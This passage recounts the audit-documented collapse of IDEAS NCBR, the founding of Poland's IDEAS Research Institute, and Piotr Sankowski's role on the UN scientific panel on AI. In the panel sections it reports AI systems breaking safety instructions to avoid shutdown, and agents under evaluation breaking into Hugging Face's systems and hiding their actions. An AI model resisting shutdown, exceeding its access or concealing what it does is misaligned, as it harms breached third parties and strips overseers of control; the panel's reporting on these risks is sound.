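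Part of the reason is that the centre's first research groups had started less than two years earlier. Małachowski told the auditors that basic research usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the stage of development work and patents, and about ten more to reach the market. NIK answered that the 2020 plan was to develop technologies that might become important within three to five years, with only a fifth of the groups reserved for basic research. The auditors said that if the company had done only basic research for four years, it had not even begun the applied work set out in its founding deed.

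Long delays are normal for basic research, but they do not explain why NCBR promised quick results in 2020 or why it later stopped measuring progress towards them. The auditors thought the weak 2023 targets might have led the company to neglect commercialisation. That is plausible, though the company had also missed the stricter 2020 targets while they were in force.

In October 2023 the education and science ministry dropped funding for NCBR's companies from its plans for the agency's 2024 grant. On 13 February 2024 the science ministry asked NCBR to start nothing new that cost money. As a result, IDEAS NCBR suspended its preparations for the three deployments in the 2023 plan.

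Wieczorek agreed on 15 March to more capital for IDEAS NCBR, one day after NCBR repeated its request. Even so, NIK found that NCBR's companies could not take on new work for several months. A ministry official later told the auditors that the February request had never covered work already under way, while NCBR said it had deliberately read the instructions cautiously. Some of the delay may therefore have come from NCBR's caution rather than from the ministry.

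The restrictions stopped the company's most concrete attempt at practical use just as it was beginning. The research leaders then left, and the company had nobody to resume the work. The restrictions cannot explain the lack of revenue in 2023, the year the deputy minister cited. They also did not clearly prevent a finished product in 2024, because the three deployments were not due until the end of 2028.

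### What the change cost

NIK's figures show how much of the company disappeared within six months of Borowik's arrival.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 163 | 135 | 90 |
| Scientific division | 120 | 93 | 54 |

The scientific division lost more than half its people. Every research leader resigned between 2 October 2024 and 28 February 2025, including the temporary head of Sankowski's old group. NCBR had let the scientific council's term lapse in July 2024, before the selection, and all the council's members later resigned. Borowik's management board decided not to renew it and suggested a council of entrepreneurs instead.

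The company still produced 37 publications in the second half of 2024, many of them presumably from research begun under Sankowski. But by early 2025, NIK judged that the company had practically lost its ability to do research. Its operating costs since its founding had reached PLN 83 million.

The auditors blamed NCBR, which had known before the vote that most of the leaders were prepared to leave but neither took this into account in the selection nor arranged for successors. Małachowski questioned the form of the warning, an unsigned Word document with untidy scans of emails. NIK pointed out that the emails came from the leaders' and council members' addresses, and that NCBR could have checked with them if it had doubts. Małachowski also said that the management board was responsible for hiring and keeping research leaders, and that their requests to leave began to arrive only around the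 end of November. By then NCBR had known of their intentions for two months.

The research leaders' threat to resign did not oblige the board to reappoint Sankowski. If staff could veto a president this way, no owner could change the direction of a research centre. But an owner that overrules its researchers needs a plan for replacing them, and NCBR had none. The company hoped to work with Sankowski again and planned to look for a new leader for his group. On 18 November its management met Małachowski and a deputy science minister to discuss the company's future, and invited the research leaders to attend. By then the government had already promised Sankowski an institute of his own.

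That promise probably made it easier for researchers to leave, since they might work with Sankowski again. It also meant that people who left could continue their work elsewhere in Poland, so the fall in staff measures the damage to IDEAS NCBR, not the loss to Polish science. The disruption still cost the state money, and it now had to build a second institution while the first one shrank.

NCBR had overseen the company poorly for years. The company had no functioning supervisory board from November 2021 to May 2022, although its founding deed required one. Fourteen people then served on a board of three to five members in less than three years, and NCBR dismissed five of them. From 2021 to 2023 the agency never used its right to inspect the company. NIK recommended that NCBR set commercial targets in proportion to the public money it spends and take care to retain a company's staff when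 choosing its managers.

### The end of IDEAS NCBR

Borowik's presidency lasted less than eight months. On 31 March 2025 the company appointed a team to prepare a merger with Akces NCBR, another of the agency's companies, which supports start-ups. Borowik was removed in May, and from 27 May the chair of the supervisory board carried out his duties. NIK does not give the reason for his removal. On 22 July the board opened another competition for president, according to an official notice from IDEAS NCBR (2025).

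Akces NCBR had also struggled with commercialisation. By the end of March 2025, it had cost PLN 17.8 million and earned nothing from outside NCBR. IDEAS NCBR says it has been part of Akces NCBR since 12 December 2025.

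## The IDEAS Research Institute, the UN panel and his views on AI policy

The science minister had hoped to open Sankowski's new institute, the IDEAS Research Institute, by 1 January 2025. The Polish cabinet (Rada Ministrów) created it on 25 February through the regulation *w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (2025), and it entered the official register on 15 April. The institute is legally separate from IDEAS NCBR.

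### Tasks and starting funds

The regulation gives the institute six tasks and divides their supervision between the digital affairs minister and the defence minister.

| Task | Supervising minister |
|---|---|
| Research and development in the natural sciences, engineering and social sciences, especially using AI | Digital affairs |
| Research on military cybersecurity and national defence, and putting it into use | Defence |
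| Adapting research results for practical use | Digital affairs |
| International cooperation | Digital affairs |
| Using research results in services for public administration | Digital affairs |
| Other tasks that a supervising minister assigns | Whichever minister assigns the task |

The institute that the government set up in response to the 2024 dispute is not limited to basic research, since three of its six tasks require it to put research to use. However, the government changed who was expected to use the results. NCBR had wanted IDEAS NCBR to reach the market through licences and start-ups. The new institute answers to two ministries that can use its work themselves, and the regulation does not mention commercialisation.

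The digital affairs minister provided PLN 20 million, basic equipment and free use of offices at the ministry's address in Warsaw. The money would have covered about seven months of IDEAS NCBR's operating costs in 2024.

### How its design differs from the company's

The Minister of Digital Affairs and the Minister of National Defence set out the institute's internal rules in an April 2025 statute, *w sprawie nadania statutu Instytutowi Badawczemu IDEAS* (2025).

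| | IDEAS NCBR | IDEAS Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Limited company | State research institute |
| Oversight | NCBR, through a supervisory board | Two ministers |
| Scientific council | Advisory, with eight members in 2024 | Governing body with 25 seats |
| Start-ups | At least five expected under the 2020 plan | May support them, with no target |
| Long-term funding | NCBR planned capital up to 2028 | PLN 20 million to start, with no multi-year plan by July 2025 |

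The largest change is to the scientific council, which could only advise at IDEAS NCBR but is one of the institute's two governing bodies, alongside the director. It must meet at least every three months. Ten seats go to the institute's own research staff, five to representatives of each minister, and five to outside scientists with foreign partners or to entrepreneurs with relevant experience.

A resolution needs a simple majority of the members entitled to vote, which is 13 if all 25 seats are filled. Neither the staff nor the ministers' representatives can reach that number alone. In 2024 the research leaders had no formal say in the company's decisions and could only warn that they would leave. At the institute, researchers can object through the council, but the other members can outvote them.

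The ministers have more direct control over the deputy directors. Each minister appoints and dismisses the deputy responsible for that minister's tasks, and sets the deputy's pay. The director runs the institute and decides everything outside the council's powers, but doesn't choose these deputies.

The statute also sets rules for hiring scientists. The director must advertise each post for at least 14 days, including on the European Commission's jobs portal for researchers. A committee that excludes the director then assesses the candidates using a method that makes their results comparable, and the director publishes the outcome. IDEAS NCBR's supervisory board kept no such assessment when it chose Borowik over Sankowski. But the statute has no procedure for choosing the director, which the general law on research institutes covers.

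### The government's answer to parliament

In June 2025 four members of parliament sent the government ten questions about the institute. Dariusz Standerski, a secretary of state at the digital affairs ministry, replied on 16 July that the institute had no multi-year strategy yet, only plans for 2025 and 2026, and was still preparing its rules on conflicts of interest (Standerski, 2025). He pointed out that the institute had been operating for just 11 weeks.

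That is a reasonable explanation for unfinished documents, but his answer about targets was less satisfactory. The members of parliament had asked whether the institute would have measurable goals for its first three years, such as numbers of publications, deployments or commercial results. Standerski said that the grant agreement with the ministry set goals for 2025, but he did not say what they were. Outsiders could not tell from his reply whether these goals measured practical use any better than IDEAS NCBR's targets had.

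The institute was also working on a plan to raise money from sources such as the National Science Centre and Horizon Europe. It was not in formal talks with universities.

The scientific council will set the general rules for sharing results, but when a minister commissions work, the ministry has the rights to the results and decides whether to release them. Some secrecy is unavoidable in military cybersecurity, but it could make it harder to recruit academic scientists, who build their careers on published work. The effect will depend on how much of the institute's research the ministries commission.

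### Funding and partners since then

In December 2025 the science ministry awarded the institute a subsidy of about PLN 1.39 million for that year, according to the notice *o wysokości subwencji ze środków finansowych na utrzymanie i rozwój potencjału badawczego* (2025). Research institutes receive this subsidy to maintain their research, and the ministry calculates it partly from the number of research staff. The subsidy was much smaller than the PLN 20 million from the digital affairs minister.

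The institute has taken over much of IDEAS NCBR's scientific network. Tomasz Trzciński, who led the company's computer vision group, is now the institute's director for research and development. He still heads ELLIS's Warsaw unit, which has moved to the institute. The University of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology became joint hosts of the unit in December 2025, five months after Standerski reported no formal talks with universities.

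In November 2026 the institute joined the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) as its only Polish partner, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). ELAI had won a European Commission competition to test a "virtual institute", in which researchers work together while staying at their own institutions. The University of Copenhagen leads ELAI, and the partners include Oxford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. Work is due to start on 1 January 2027, once the grant agreement is signed.

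Trzciński said that taking part put the institute among Europe's leading AI research centres. Being chosen as a partner is good evidence of its scientific standing, but the money is modest. The Commission has set aside €17 million over five years for 33 partner institutions. An equal split would give each about €100,000 a year, enough for one or two researchers. The institute is likely to gain more from working with the other centres and from any later European funding this leads to.

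### The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects to inform governments, without telling them which policies to adopt. On 4 February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates. Sankowski was the only Pole among them, according to Science in Poland's *Poland's Professor Piotr Sankowski joins UN global panel on AI*.

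The General Assembly appointed the panel's members over the objections of the United States. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. ELLIS (2026) reported that Sankowski is one of four members from its network.

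Sankowski called the appointment "a tremendous honor, but above all, a significant commitment". In his statement, he described the panel's task neutrally and did not say which opportunities or risks he considered most important. His profile in the panel's *Panel Members* lists algorithms and AI as his specialities and mentions his ERC grants, the institute and MIM Solutions.

Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. This promise matters in Sankowski's case because two Polish ministers supervise the institute he directs. Other members work for companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

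### The panel's first findings

The panel first met in March 2026. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, it published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

Much of the warning concerns AI agents, systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a system that can handle one-hour tasks would handle eight-hour tasks after three doublings, or 12 to 21 months. The panel also found that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

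The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may regulate on weak evidence, but strong evidence may come too late to prevent the harm. The panel does not resolve this dilemma, because its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. It argues that countries need more people who can test and assess advanced systems, and says that even many rich countries lack them. The IDEAS Research Institute could help Poland with this, since its statute allows it to provide expert analysis for the state's AI policy.

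The whole panel produced the report, and the list of members does not show who wrote which part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a broad consensus and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Sankowski's membership therefore suggests that he agrees with the report in general, but it is not evidence of his view on any particular risk.

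The panel went further in September, in a brief on a security breach that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bengio said in the brief's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

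The panel drew two lessons from the breach. The simpler one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which companies already know how to improve. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Better security would limit the damage such agents can cause but would not remove their motive. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about the risk as proof that AI will remain controllable.

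### Criticism of the panel

Eryk Salvaggio objected to the July report's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he argued that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Governments might then copy a definition that makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

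The definition does omit developers, and legal definitions often spread from one document to another. The objection applies less to the rest of the report, which says that a few companies and countries control AI development. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage naming design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

A second criticism comes from Ahmed (2026), who reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The July report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Donors with an interest in AI companies can damage trust in a panel even if they do not influence its findings. The panel's tone gives little sign of favouring the industry, since its September brief was highly critical of how companies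 train and secure their agents.

The panel also needs governments to accept its work. Tony Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies lose authority unless they balance scientific freedom with political legitimacy. This makes the American objections a serious problem. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A report that the US government ignores can still help other governments, but will have less effect on the companies that build the most advanced systems.

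### Polish talent and who profits from it

In August 2026, Sankowski commented on Poland's place in AI in a social media post responding to a joke map of Europe that labelled the country the "talented kid". He agreed with the label, but compared Poland to a bullied, studious child who does everyone else's homework for pennies while they make fortunes from it, according to Niezalezna.pl's *Ważna uwaga cenionego profesora. ″Europa ma pewną wstydliwą tajemnicę...″* (2026).

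Sankowski wrote that Poland ranks second in the world in total medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, but that Poles then write core software and train AI models for Western start-ups, whose owners collect most of the profit when the companies go public. He concluded that Poland should keep its talented people, control its own intellectual property and build companies that lead world markets. He thinks it is able to do this but lacks the courage.

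The panel's July report gives some support to his concern about ownership. It says most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to their needs, and that access to AI tools does not by itself bring equal benefits. Engineers who work mainly on other people's products may earn good wages, but their country may still have little say over how the technology develops.

The medals are weaker evidence than Sankowski suggests. Each country sends only a handful of pupils to the olympiad every year, so the results show how well Poland finds and trains its best young programmers. They are a much poorer guide to how many researchers it has, or to its investors and managers. Two years earlier, he had placed Poland on the margins of AI research. Both statements can be true if Poland loses its talent after school, as he argues, but they also suggest that talent is not enough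 to dominate a market.

A lack of computing power may also be a bigger obstacle than a lack of courage. The panel found that only a handful of organisations can afford the computing power needed to train the most powerful models. The United States and China host 90% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. A Polish company would have a better chance in areas where clever algorithms matter more than the size of the computer. That would suit Sankowski's field, but it is a narrower ambition than leading the world market for advanced technology.

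Poland can also gain from letting people leave. Polish engineers who work for foreign companies bring home wages and experience, and some later start businesses or return to universities. Sankowski worked abroad before he became a professor in Warsaw. A policy that only tried to stop people leaving would lose these benefits. It makes more sense to give them good reasons to come back, and to give foreign scientists reasons to move to Poland.

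Leszek Pacholski, a mathematician and former rector of the University of Wrocław, gave a different explanation in June 2026. He said in Nauka w Polsce's *Prof. Pacholski* (2026) that Poland has plenty of talent but too few places able to keep it. He proposed a new institute modelled on Stanford University and Israel's Weizmann Institute. His explanation is more useful than blaming a lack of courage because it points to something a government can change. It also fits the history of IDEAS NCBR, which attracted researchers with good conditions and lost them when those conditions changed.

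Sankowski has now led two new institutions, so in practice he is close to Pacholski's position. Keeping researchers in Poland is the part of Sankowski's programme that such institutions can achieve directly. Turning the researchers' work into successful companies also takes investors, customers and managers.
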